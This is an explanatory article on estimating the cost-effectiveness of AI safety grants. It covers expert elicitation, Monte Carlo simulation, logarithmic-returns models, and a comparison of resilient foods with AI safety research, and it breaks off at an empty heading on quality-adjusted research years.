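# Cost-effectiveness estimates for ranking AI safety grants: combining expert judgement with data

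## What a cost-effectiveness estimate for an AI safety grant contains

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. It includes technical research, researcher training, policy and public communication, and philanthropic funders pay for much of it through grants. To choose between grants, a funder can estimate the cost-effectiveness of each, which is the expected benefit, in a stated unit, divided by the cost. Health services have long compared treatments in this way. The method is harder to apply in AI safety because funders want to lower the chance of an event that has never happened, and no trial can measure that reduction. Counts and surveys supply some of the inputs, and the rest have to be estimated by judgement.

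AI safety funders urgently need a way to rank grants because their money has grown faster than the staff who allocate it. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by Manifund, a smaller grantmaker, expects another $250 million this year from the OpenAI Foundation and $200 million from the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, though these are best guesses and some money is listed more than once. More may come from the seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic, who have pledged 80% of their equity to charitable causes of every kind. The pledged shares were worth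 $112 billion at the price of the company's stock market debut (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint. It approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation, and it still expects to turn down good proposals.

### The parts of an estimate

The cost of a single grant is usually the amount awarded, but the total is higher when others contribute. If a university lends rooms and staff worth $100,000 to a programme with a $200,000 grant, the programme cost $300,000, and a funder who divides by $200,000 takes credit for the university's share. Assessing a grant also takes the funder's time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post from Coefficient Giving's staff, estimates that a new grantmaker there would likely move over $30 million in the first year.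 Over about 2,000 working hours, that is $15,000 an hour, so spending twenty hours on a $200,000 proposal delays $300,000 of other grants. According to the post, the delayed money mostly stays in an account for another year. For small grants, the scarce resource may therefore be grantmakers' hours, and a ranking per dollar can mislead.

The unit of benefit determines which grants a funder can compare. Ideally, it would measure the final goal, a reduction in the probability of catastrophe, which estimators express in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Since nobody can observe that reduction, many estimators use an intermediate unit, such as a researcher-year or a minute of viewing. Medicine also uses intermediate measures, called surrogate outcomes, but has stricter rules for them. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether treatments offer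 the health service in England value for money, grades the evidence that a surrogate, such as the time before a cancer progresses, can stand in for survival or quality of life. The lowest level of evidence is biological plausibility, the next is a consistent association between the surrogate and the final outcome, and the highest is randomised trials in which the treatment affected both. The evidence for researcher-years as a surrogate for lower risk is at the lowest level. NICE also compares treatments using a common unit, the quality-adjusted life year, and a maximum acceptable price of £25,000 to £35,000 for each one gained. AI safety funders have not agreed on a common unit or a maximum price.

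The estimator links a grant's cost to its benefit by multiplying a chain of factors. An error in any one factor therefore changes the result in the same proportion. If one factor is twice as large, the estimate doubles, however carefully the others were measured.

One factor in the chain must account for the counterfactual, what would have happened without the grant, because only the difference counts as benefit. A participant in a training programme might have entered the field anyway, or the job they took might have gone to somebody nearly as good. Another funder might also have paid for the programme, in which case the first funder's money in effect bought whatever the second funder did with the money it saved.

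The last component is a discount rate, which an estimator applies if they think a benefit next year is worth less than the same benefit now. NICE's standard rate is 3.5% a year for both costs and health effects. In AI safety, the case for a much higher rate rests on the belief that transformative systems may arrive within a few years, after which safety research would come too late. Coefficient Giving similarly argues that a dollar today is worth more to organisations than a dollar in two years, because they need calendar time to hire and plan.

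### An invented grant

Suppose a funder gives $200,000 to a training programme for 40 people. A later survey finds 15% of them working in AI safety. The funder judges that 40% of those are there because of the programme, and assumes each will stay for five years.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from | Running result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | count | 40 people |
| Share later in AI safety work | 15% | survey | 6 people |
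| Share of those who are there because of the programme | 40% | judgement | 2.4 people |
| Years each | 5 | assumption | 12 researcher-years |
| Cost | $200,000 | accounts | 60 researcher-years per $1 million |

If the judged share is 10% and everything else stays the same, the programme yields 3 researcher-years, or 15 per $1 million. If the share is 70%, it yields 21, or 105 per $1 million. Two reasonable people who agree on every recorded fact about this grant can therefore differ by a factor of seven about its value, which is enough to move it from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

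The survey is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the funder wants to know about the next cohort, 40 people is a small sample. With 6 out of 40, a 90% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 8% to 26%, which alone varies the result between 32 and 106. A larger survey would narrow the interval, but no survey of participants directly shows what they would have done without the programme.

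The estimate changes again with a research discount rate, the yearly rate at which later research counts for less than research done now. At 3.5% a year, a health economist's rate, five years of work that begin at once count as 4.7 years, and the estimate falls only from 60 to 56. At 20%, a rate some AI safety funders would defend, the same work counts as 3.4 years, and the estimate falls to 40. If the participants are students who need three more years of study before they start, the 20% rate cuts the estimate by about two thirds, from 60 to 21.

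The figure of 60 is an average, all the researcher-years divided by all the dollars. A funder deciding whether to give the programme a second $200,000 needs the marginal figure, which is what the next dollar buys. It may be lower than the average, because the next forty applicants may be weaker than the first. This is one reason a well-regarded organisation can have an unfilled budget while a large funder has money to spend. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* lists several reasons in response to a reader's question about this, including that a group could use more money to good effect and still fall below the funder's required return at the current margin.

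### Judgements as distributions

Somebody who answers "40%" usually has a range of values in mind, centred on 40%, and the width of that range matters. A subjective probability is a person's degree of belief that something is or will be true, given as a number from 0 to 1. A distribution extends this idea to a quantity by dividing the person's belief among all the values the quantity might take.

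Monte Carlo simulation is the usual way to carry such distributions through a calculation. A computer draws one value from the distribution for each uncertain input, multiplies the values along the chain and stores the answer, then repeats this, typically thousands of times. The stored answers form a distribution for the result, which gives the analyst a mean, a median and an interval. In the invented grant, if the judged share is equally likely to be anywhere from 10% to 70% and the other inputs are fixed, the results are spread evenly from 15 to 105, with a mean of 60. NICE prefers estimates from simulations of this kind unless the model is linear, and asks analysts to justify each distribution from the evidence. It also asks for enough runs to keep the random sampling error small.

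The draws need not be independent, and in AI safety they often should not be. If a programme admits only people already committed to the field, many of them will work in AI safety later, but few of those will be there because of the programme. A programme that recruits sceptics would show the reverse. If the funder does not know which sort it has, it might give even odds to two cases: 25% in the field later with a judged share of 20%, or 5% in the field later with a judged share of 60%. The averages are still 15% and 40%, and multiplying them still gives 60 per $1 million. Working out each case first and then averaging gives 40. NICE tells analysts to consider such correlations. An estimator who enters separate distributions in separate spreadsheet cells has in effect assumed that the quantities are uncorrelated.

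### Why the mean and the median part company

Many inputs in this field are uncertain by orders of magnitude, such as how much one researcher-year lowers the risk of catastrophe. Estimators often describe such a quantity with a lognormal distribution, which means its logarithm follows a bell curve. The quantity is then always positive, and it is as likely to be more than ten times its median as less than a tenth of it.

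Equal odds in ratios are not equal weights in a sum. If the median is 1, a draw of 10 adds 9 to the median, while a draw of one tenth takes away only 0.9. The mean therefore sits above the median, and the formula for the gap is short. For a lognormal with median *m*, whose logarithm has standard deviation σ,

mean = *m* × e^(σ²/2).

If an input is lognormal and its 90% interval runs from a tenth of the median to ten times the median, then σ = ln 10 / 1.645, or about 1.40, and the mean is about 2.7 times the median. If the interval runs from a fifth of the median to five times the median, the mean is about 1.6 times the median. The product of two independent inputs with the wider interval has a mean about 7 times its median, and for three such inputs the ratio is about 19.

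Choosing between medians and means can reverse a ranking. Suppose grant A has an estimate of 60, known almost exactly, and grant B has a median of 40 with the wide interval, which makes its mean about 107. A funder would pick A when sorting by medians but B when sorting by means.

Expected benefit is a mean, so the second funder is following the definition, but B's mean depends heavily on extreme values. In a lognormal this wide, the highest 5% of draws supply about 40% of the mean, and those draws describe cases that nobody has observed. An expert who gave an interval from a tenth to ten times may have had no view about values outside it, which then come from the analyst's choice of curve. (The simulation also adds error. With 100 draws the standard error is about a quarter of the mean, and it takes 10,000 to bring it down to 2.5%.) Reporting both figures is a reasonable habit, since a large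 gap between them is a sign that the estimate depends heavily on its tail. The highest estimates in particular need correcting downwards, because the top of any list of noisy estimates tends to contain the largest upward errors.

### Scoring a judgement and updating it

When judgements carry this much weight, it matters how good people are at making them. A person is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match outcomes, so that about 70% of the events to which they give a 70% chance happen. The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts as the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

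- Forecast 70%, and the event happens: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.
- Forecast 70%, and the event does not happen: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards telling cases apart as well as calibration, and ranking grants requires telling cases apart. Someone who gives 70% to each of ten events, seven of which happen, is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% to everything. A forecaster who gave 90% to the seven events that happened and 10% to the other three would score 0.01.

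A funder could score a programme officer's forecast on the statement "at least six of these forty people will be working in AI safety in two years' time". The judged share in the invented grant can't be scored this way, because nobody sees the same forty people both with and without the programme. A good record on forecasts that can be scored is some evidence of skill at estimating the judged share, but the funder has to judge how strong that evidence is.

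When data are available, they should shift a prior belief rather than replace it. Bayes' rule determines how much: the updated (posterior) probability of each possible value is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data if that value were true. For a share, this can be done by adding counts of people. Suppose that before the survey the funder expected 30% of participants to end up in AI safety, based on similar programmes, and held this belief about as firmly as if it had already watched 20 people, 6 of whom did so (formally, a beta prior with parameters 6 and 14). The survey then finds 6 out of 40. The combined count is 12 out of 60, or 20%, which gives an estimate of 80 researcher-years per $1 million, compared with 120 from the prior alone and 60 from the survey alone. If the survey had instead found 60 out of 400, the updated share would have been 15.7%, close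 to the survey's own 15%, because the larger sample would have outweighed the prior.

With no data on the counterfactual, the posterior for the judged share equals the prior, so the funder's initial opinion enters the ranking unchanged.

### How health economics elicits expert judgement

Health economists often lack the data they need. For example, a new cancer drug may have two years of trial results when the cost-effectiveness model needs twenty years of survival data. When trials, observational studies and registries don't provide the data, NICE accepts expert elicitation as evidence, but warns that it carries a risk of bias and high uncertainty. NICE prefers structured methods, in which experts state probability distributions under a fixed protocol, usually after training in common errors of judgement.

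Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) describe those errors in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*. An expert may settle on an initial number and adjust too little from it (anchoring), or may judge an event likely because examples come easily to mind (availability). Motivation also distorts judgement, even without a formal conflict of interest. This motivational bias seems worse in AI safety, where the people who know a training programme best are often those who ran it, went through it or paid for it.

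*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) sets out a fairly complete procedure for collecting expert judgements. Analysts recruit at least five experts for their knowledge of the subject, record their interests, train them and pilot the questions. They ask about simple quantities that an expert might observe, such as a proportion of patients, and avoid odds ratios and regression coefficients. They question each expert alone before any discussion. They then fit a probability distribution to each expert's answers and average the distributions with equal weights (linear pooling).

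For the invented grant, a facilitator might ask: "Of 100 people like these who now work in AI safety, how many would be doing so if the programme had never run?" One way to record the answer is "chips and bins", in which the expert places twenty chips, each representing a 5% probability, in bins marked 0 to 10, 10 to 20 and so on. Subtracting the answer from 100 gives the judged share. Suppose one expert's share is near 15% and another's is near 65%. The pooled distribution has two humps and a mean of 40%, which neither expert believes. The mean is still the right number to use in an expected value, but a funder who sees only "40%" would not know that the panel was split between estimates of about 22 and 98 per $1 million. For this reason, Bojke and colleagues want the facilitator to find out why experts differ.

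Other protocols combine opinions differently. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts first answer alone and then seek a consensus with a facilitator. If they can't reach one, they consider how a rational impartial observer would describe the group's views. *Pain score distribution* (2026) uses this framework to obtain prior distributions for Bayes' rule on elbow replacement after a fracture, where the published evidence is largely case series. The Delphi method sends each expert anonymous summaries of the group's answers, and the experts revise their own over several rounds. Cooke's classical method, which is closest to the logic of the Brier score, tests every expert on questions whose answers the analyst already knows and gives more weight to those who do well. Soares and colleagues cite a panel on antibiotic resistance in which the ten test questions concerned resistance rates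 from past years and the real questions concerned future ones. A panel on training programmes could do the same with the careers of earlier cohorts, but a panel estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe would have no past cases to use as test questions.

There is little evidence that any of these methods beats the others. In *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016) invited 27 clinical experts to an exercise that elicited the same inputs to a published model in two ways, because little research had compared methods. Bojke and colleagues ran simulated experiments in which the correct distribution was known. Participants who revised their answers after seeing the group's were no more or less accurate than those who did not. The team found little empirical support for almost every choice in designing an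 elicitation.

Practice also falls short of the recipe. Soares and colleagues cite a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, in which 23 used some form of expert elicitation, for 173 inputs in all, and only four appraisals gave specific detail on the method. *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment* (Forsyth, Uttley and colleagues, 2025) examined 35 later cancer appraisals and found four that had used a structured method for long-term survival. Even in those four, the companies mostly used the experts' distributions as a rough check on survival curves, and seldom as inputs to the model.

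## Estimating the marginal dollar from the size of the risk and of the field

The calculation for the invented training grant began with forty participants and worked forward to researcher-years. An estimator can also start with the total probability of an AI catastrophe and estimate how much it would fall if the whole field had a little more money. The result is in basis points of risk per dollar, and the only inputs are the size of the risk, the size of the field and the effect of enlarging the field. Nobody can look up that effect, so the estimator has to choose a shape for the returns to spending and then a number that sets the scale.

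### Logarithmic returns

Most models of this kind assume logarithmic returns, so each doubling of spending lowers the risk by the same amount. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) bases this assumption on ignorance about how hard the problem is. Suppose that making advanced AI safe takes some fixed amount of work, and nobody knows whether it would cost $100 million or $100 billion. Someone this uncertain might spread their belief evenly over orders of magnitude, so that the true cost is as likely to lie between $1 billion and $2 billion as between $2 billion and $4 billion. Each doubling of total spending then has the same chance of solving the problem, although it costs twice as much as the previous doubling.

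Let *Z* be yearly spending now and *d* the fall in the probability of catastrophe if that spending doubles. If spending rises from *Z* to *Y*, the risk falls by *d* × log₂(*Y*/*Z*). The slope of this curve at *Y* = *Z* is the value of the marginal dollar:

reduction in risk per dollar = *d* / (*Z* ln 2).

Since ln 2 is about 0.693, one basis point costs 0.0001 × 0.693 × *Z* / *d*. With the illustrative values *d* = 1 percentage point and *Z* = $200 million, that is about $1.4 million. Over the whole doubling, $200 million buys 100 basis points, an average of $2 million each, so the first extra dollar buys about 1.4 times as much as the average dollar.

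| Effect of a doubling (*d*) | Cost per basis point, *Z* = $200 million | Cost per basis point, *Z* = $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | $139 million | $693 million |
| 0.1 percentage points | $14 million | $69 million |
| 1 percentage point | $1.4 million | $6.9 million |
| 5 percentage points | $0.28 million | $1.4 million |

The right-hand column is closer to the present, since Coefficient Giving alone is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. A funder can estimate *Z* to within about a factor of two from published budgets. Every value of *d* in the table is defensible, and the price varies by a factor of 500 across that range.

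Ambiguous wording in the question can also change the estimate by a large factor. Cotton-Barratt's argument concerns all the work done before a solution is needed, not one year's worth. If an expert who answers "one percentage point" is imagining that the field has twice its budget for ten years, the doubling costs $2 billion, not $200 million, and a basis point costs $14 million. Experts also often answer in relative terms. A 5% relative cut is one percentage point if the risk is 20%, but 0.05 percentage points if the risk is 1%, so the cost per basis point depends, through *d*, on the disputed probability of catastrophe.

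### The Global Priorities Project's proposal

Cotton-Barratt, of the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Project in Oxford, used the logarithmic assumption to compare safety work that would be useful if human-level AI arrived within 20 years with work that would be useful if it arrived in 20 to 70 years. He multiplied three ratios, each comparing the early scenario with the late one: how likely it was, how relevant present work would be to it, and how scarce its total resources would be. Researchers at the institute gave eight estimates for the first ratio and five for each of the others. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3, so a unit of work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as a unit on the late one.

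Cotton-Barratt then built an alternative model in which work done today attracts more work later, so that a 1% boost to the field persists as the field grows. In that model the relevant comparison is how much work each problem has received so far. The median answer was that the later problem had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and favours the later scenario. The disagreement among the researchers mattered even more than the choice of model. In the three-ratio model, multiplying the lowest answers gives 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt noted that swapping one person's estimates for another's might reverse the conclusion.

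In 2015 the Global Priorities Project proposed to model the marginal cost-effectiveness of extra resources in AI safety. According to the abstract published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that ran a grant programme for AI safety research, the project would take probability distributions for the arrival of human-level AI from existing work. It would estimate "near-sightedness", the tendency to prepare badly for distant problems, from historical predictions about how to deal with coming challenges, and obtain other key parameters through expert elicitation. Cotton-Barratt planned to combine these inputs into a joint probability distribution, including their correlations, and use it to advise funders and policymakers. The Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* lists a recommended grant of $119,670.

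The output was more modest than the plan. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, reports a presentation at a one-day workshop in Oxford, informal models of the parameters likely to be crucial, and a new belief that the model should separate scenarios in which one AI-enabled actor gains a decisive advantage from those in which none does. Cotton-Barratt's colleague Max Dalton built a mathematical model of how money and people turn into progress on a safety problem. It suited technical research better than strategy research, whose effects are harder to trace. Kumar mentions neither a finished joint distribution nor an estimate of near-sightedness from historical data, the most original of the planned inputs.

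### From the field to one more researcher

Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey, also at the Future of Humanity Institute, produced a simpler tool that had more influence, a calculator on the Global Priorities Project's website for people considering a career in AI safety. *How much does work in AI safety help the world* describes it. The user estimates the risk that will remain after all the expected safety work, the size of the research community when dangerous systems arrive, and the share of bad outcomes that doubling the work would avert. One early reader complained that the tool had replaced one confusing probability with two. Another objected that the eventual size of the field is a poor guide, because some research has to happen in sequence, which makes early work worth more per person. The reply was that this error was probably smaller than a factor of ten, because a field that ends up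 larger was probably also larger earlier.

Two years after the proposal, the Oxford Prioritisation Project adapted this method to a funding decision. The volunteer group spent January to May 2017 deciding where to give £10,000, and one candidate was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. The group's model estimated four quantities: the value of the far future, the probability that AI causes human extinction, the reduction in that risk from one more researcher, and the cost of one more researcher. None of these measures the quality of MIRI's research, so the same model would apply to any organisation that hires safety researchers at a similar cost. In *Oxford Prioritisation Project review*, Lagerros and Sittler (2017) judged that the project had less impact than they expected in many areas but had produced useful quantitative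 models.

### Resilient foods against AI safety

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022), a peer-reviewed paper, later used the MIRI model for one side of a comparison. It compares how much a dollar improves the long-term future when spent on safety research for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and when spent on "resilient foods", which people could produce with little sunlight after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption. Examples include mushrooms, seaweed and protein from gas-eating bacteria. The paper measures benefit as a share of humanity's future potential. If an AI catastrophe would destroy all of that potential, a basis point of it is the same as a basis point of risk.

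On the AI side, the team used these inputs:

| Input | 5th to 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk from all causes over 100 years | 2.3% to 38% | 16% |
| Share of that risk due to AGI | 6.4% to 58% | 26% |
| Risk from AGI, estimated directly | 0.8% to 20% | 8% |
| Safety researchers when risky systems arrive | 90 to 1,000 | 500 |
| Share of bad outcomes averted by doubling all safety work | 0.1% to 10% | 3% |
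| Researchers eventually added for each one added now | 0.75 to 5 | 2.3 |
| Cost of a researcher's whole career | $3 million to $10 million | $6 million |

The product of the first two rows is about 4%. The team gave that product two thirds of the weight and the direct estimate one third, which makes the risk from AGI about 5.4%. Doubling the field adds 500 researchers and averts 3% of this risk. The first of them does 1.4 times as much as the average, for the reason given above, and brings in 2.3 researchers in the long run. At a lifetime cost of $6 million per researcher, this comes to about $57 million per basis point. The marginal formula gives nearly the same answer if *Z* is the lifetime cost of the field, 500 × $6 million = $3 billion, and we divide the resulting cost per basis point by 2.3 to allow for the extra researchers. The simulated results were much more spread out than one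 would guess from the product of the means, with a 90% interval equivalent to $10 million to $5 billion per basis point.

The team built two versions of the model for resilient foods. Denkenberger chose the inputs for one, drawing on a survey of researchers who study global catastrophic risk, and Sandberg chose the inputs for the other. The means were as follows.

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
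|---|---|---|
| Cost of planning and research | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years for which the preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Yearly probability of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Future potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the preparation prevents | 30% | 20% |
| Yearly probability of a 10% food shortfall | 3% | 0.9% |
| Future potential lost in such a shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
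| Share of that loss the preparation prevents | 30% | 30% |

For nuclear war, multiplying the means in the survey version gives 1.5% of humanity's future for $80 million, while Sandberg's give 0.5% for $40 million. The inputs differ sixfold on how much a war damages the future, but Sandberg's lower cost and longer horizon nearly cancel this. The two versions differ more on the smaller food shortfalls, which are about as important as nuclear war in the survey version and about a hundred times less important in Sandberg's.

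Both versions favoured resilient foods. Comparing means, the next dollar spent on them was 400 times as cost-effective as a dollar spent on AGI safety in the survey version and 100 times in Sandberg's. For the 100-millionth dollar, the ratios were 6 and 4. The team also reported the probability that resilient foods were better, which depends less on extreme draws. For the next dollar, it was 98% in the survey version and 99% in Sandberg's, and for the 100-millionth it was 84% and 93%.

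Much of the ratio of 400 comes from assuming logarithmic returns, which make the marginal value inversely proportional to past spending and therefore enormous when past spending is close to zero. The team counted less than $1 million of past spending on resilient foods. They also acknowledged that commercial spending on mushrooms and gas-eating bacteria had covered easily tens of millions of dollars' worth of work that catastrophe preparation would otherwise have had to fund. If $20 million of that counts, and the next $100 million still achieves as much in total, the ratio falls to about 50. They defended the high figure by arguing that the first steps, such as making sure national leaders know these foods exist, are cheap and nobody has taken them.

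### Whether the two sides got equal care

The team put much more work into the food side than the AI side. The food submodel had two sets of inputs, one from a survey and one from Sandberg. It also allowed for the possibility that a backup food supply makes governments less afraid of nuclear war, and used a Bayesian update to adjust the probability of war for each year without one. Both versions used the same AI submodel, which was not based on a survey. The team tested how sensitive the results were to the food inputs, and found that the next dollar would do more good on AGI safety than on foods only if three inputs in the survey version, or five in Sandberg's, took pessimistic values at the same time. They did not run this test on the AI inputs, reasoning that the Oxford Prioritisation Project had already considered those uncertainties.

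The missing test is easy to do roughly, because the mean benefit of AI safety is proportional to each of its main factors. If the risk from AGI is 20% rather than 5.4%, and doubling safety work averts 5% of it rather than 3%, AI safety becomes about six times as cost-effective. The 100-millionth dollar spent on resilient foods then has no advantage over AI safety. The next dollar spent on foods would still be more cost-effective, by a factor of about 65 in the survey version, if the figure of less than $1 million for past spending is right.

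The survey is weak evidence. ALLFED, an organisation that promotes resilient foods, sent it to 32 researchers and got eight replies, four of them from its own affiliates and two from the paper's authors. Denkenberger and colleagues say these respondents would probably overstate both the damage from nuclear war and the benefit of resilient foods. Eight experts is enough under the elicitation protocols used in health economics, but affiliates of an organisation with a stake in the answer should not make up half the panel.

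Some of the choices favoured AI safety, however. The team raised the risk estimates above those in the original Oxford model and used a 100-year horizon for AI. They also assumed that each new researcher would eventually lead to 2.3 researchers, but left the others' salaries out of the cost. An earlier version, *Cost-effectiveness of foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, 2018), reported that better-behaved distributions in the AI submodel had doubled the cost-effectiveness of AI safety. The comparison therefore gives the two sides unequal attention but does not consistently favour either.

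A result about marginal dollars is also weak evidence about how large each field should be, because a small, neglected field can make better use of the next dollar and still deserve the smaller budget. In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues made a similar comparison for preparations against a collapse of industry, and concluded that AGI safety is more important overall and should receive more money in total.

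### Where the effect of a doubling comes from

More recent calculators have no better basis for *d*. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, assumes that each doubling of cumulative research effort cuts the risk by 5% in relative terms. The figure comes from an internet forum comment that suggested 5% to 10%, and the student writes that "nobody has measured it empirically." The calculator also shows how easily a wrong input can affect the final estimate. The student attributed a 0.75% probability of AI catastrophe to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters whose actual estimate was 25%. A member of the group pointed this out in May 2026, after publication. Replacing 0.75% with 25% multiplies the estimated benefit by 33.

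*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, another forum post, shows how much depends on the shape of the curve. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, or a hundredth of a basis point. The post works out what one more professional would avert under different assumptions:

- With logarithmic returns, and a workforce of 100,000 that would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, the answer is 49 microdooms. The current workforce is taken to be 350, and each doubling is implicitly worth 1.2 percentage points.
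- With a straight line, on which growth from 350 people to 10,000 lowers the risk by 10 points, the answer is 10 microdooms.

The post also gives a figure of 286 microdooms, which is the average per person. It supposes that the present workforce lowers the risk by 10 percentage points in total, and divides that by 350 people. Because the post assumes that a tenth of the people do nine tenths of the good, the median professional averts only 31 microdooms. A funder who used 286 to value the next hire would be treating an average as a marginal estimate, and would also be assuming that a typical hire achieves as much as the mean.

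All of these calculations assume that *d* is positive. A commenter on the student's calculator argued that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to commercialise, which sped up its development. The student suggested a 90% chance that doubling the staff cuts the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The expected cut is then 8%, so a small chance of harm makes little difference to the cost of a basis point. If the chance of harm were 45%, the expected cut would be only 1%, and a basis point would cost ten times as much as it would with no chance of harm. The commenter thought adjusting the input was not enough, and that anyone entering the field should first be able to explain why past work did harm and how they would avoid repeating it.

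### A model with the learning process inside it

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) contains a more elaborate model of returns to safety research. Gan, an economist, models an AI company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and paying customers during an 18-month period of rapid progress. Gan asks whether any extra computing power for safety research should come from the customers or from capability research.

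Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, and the monthly hazard of catastrophe is multiplied by e^(−*S*), so each unit of knowledge cuts all later hazard by the same proportion. The rate of learning depends on *s*, the share of computing power that goes to safety:

learning rate = ½ + ½ √(*s* / 5%).

Half of the learning happens without dedicated computing power, for example from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power dedicated to it. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% raises the learning rate by 0.21, and doubling again to 20% raises it by a further 0.29. The two increases would be equal if returns were logarithmic.

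Gan derives four propositions from the equations, and they hold for a wide range of numerical values:

- Taking computing power from capability research buys the same safety knowledge as taking it from customers, but it also slows progress. Knowledge then has longer to build up before each dangerous level of capability, while the world spends longer exposed at each level. Either effect can be the larger.
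- Capability research is the cheaper source when finishing the period of rapid progress would improve customers' service by less than a certain threshold. If finishing brings a large improvement, delay is expensive and customers should pay.
- Once customers have little enough computing power left, capability research becomes the cheaper source, provided that slowing it still reduces the hazard by some minimum fraction of what customer funding achieves.
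- The ratio of safety computing to customer computing should fall over time, because early knowledge protects against more of the remaining hazard. This requires that safety research does not become much more productive as the models improve.

Gan takes the 18 months and a 75% probability of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes the square root and the initial division of computing power (50% capability research, 5% safety, 45% customers). Gan fits the productivity of safety research, which has the same role as *d*, to another of the group's judgements, that a safety regime would lower the probability to 40%. Gan interprets this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and calls that interpretation a modelling choice.

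In Gan's model, safety computing taken from customers and concentrated early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. If the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. Both reductions amount to cutting cumulative hazard, the quantity that the model adds up month by month, by about half. The cuts match because Gan assumed the same proportional benefit from the pause in both cases, so their size mostly reflects that one judgement. Part of the advice also depends on that judgement. In the baseline, safety computing taken from capability research removes 25% more hazard than the same amount taken from customers, but it removes less if productivity is below about 16% of the assumed level.

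Gan counts the customer services lost to safety and includes no money, so the result cannot be converted into dollars per basis point. The square root is still a useful warning when extrapolating from a small field to a large one. If a field grows tenfold, the value of the marginal dollar falls to a tenth under logarithmic returns, but only to about a third under square-root returns. A basis point that cost $1.4 million when the field spent $200 million a year would cost $14 million at $2 billion a year under logarithmic returns, or $4.4 million under square-root returns. AI safety funding is growing fast enough for the difference to matter within a few years, and there are no data yet to show which curve fits better.

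### Telling two grants apart

The obvious objection to all these models is that they value the field rather than the individual grant. At $1.4 million per basis point, a $200,000 grant buys 0.14 basis points whether it funds an excellent research group or a mediocre one. A funder comparing fifty proposals would get the same value per dollar for each.

A field-level model can still convert researcher-years into reductions in risk, and the funder can combine that conversion with estimates for particular grants. Suppose the field's $200 million a year pays for 1,000 researcher-years at $200,000 each, and doubling the field lowers the risk by one percentage point. By the marginal formula, one more researcher-year then lowers the risk by 0.14 basis points. The invented training grant produced 60 researcher-years per $1 million, which is 8.7 basis points, or about $115,000 per basis point. If the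 funder's judged share is 10% instead of 40%, the cost per basis point is $460,000, and if it is 70%, the cost is $66,000. If *d*, the effect of a doubling, is ten times smaller, all three costs rise tenfold and their order stays the same. When a funder compares grants that all produce researcher-years of similar quality, *d* cancels out. It matters when the funder is deciding how much to spend on AI safety or comparing a grant with something outside the field.

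The exchange rate also shows that the bottom-up estimate left out the cost of employing the researchers. Each $1 million of grant money produces 60 researcher-years, which cost $12 million at $200,000 each. If that $12 million would otherwise have gone to equally good safety work, the true cost is $13 million, and the programme yields 4.6 researcher-years per $1 million, compared with 5 from ordinary hiring. The training grant looks excellent only if good candidates are scarcer than money for salaries.

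For grants in different areas, *d* no longer cancels, and the funder needs a separate *d* and *Z* for each area, much as Cotton-Barratt did for early and late scenarios. Suppose area A receives $20 million a year and a doubling there is worth 0.2 percentage points, while area B receives $100 million and a doubling is worth 0.5 points. A basis point costs about $0.7 million in A and $1.4 million in B, so the next dollar should go to A. But this ranking depends on how the funder divides the field into areas. If the funder splits A into two topics of $10 million each and still uses 0.2 points for each, the cost of a basis point halves in both, although the research hasn't changed.

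## Research years gained from training programmes, prizes and workshops

When two grants both produce research, the value of doubling the field cancels out, and the ranking depends on how much research each grant adds. Counting researcher-years measures this badly, because a professor's year on a central problem may be worth many years of a student's work on a marginal one. The most detailed attempt to weigh such differences is *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and trains researchers. The paper evaluates a prize, a social event and a workshop for people who already work in machine learning. The Center's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* evaluates four student programmes in the same way.

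### The quality-adjusted research year

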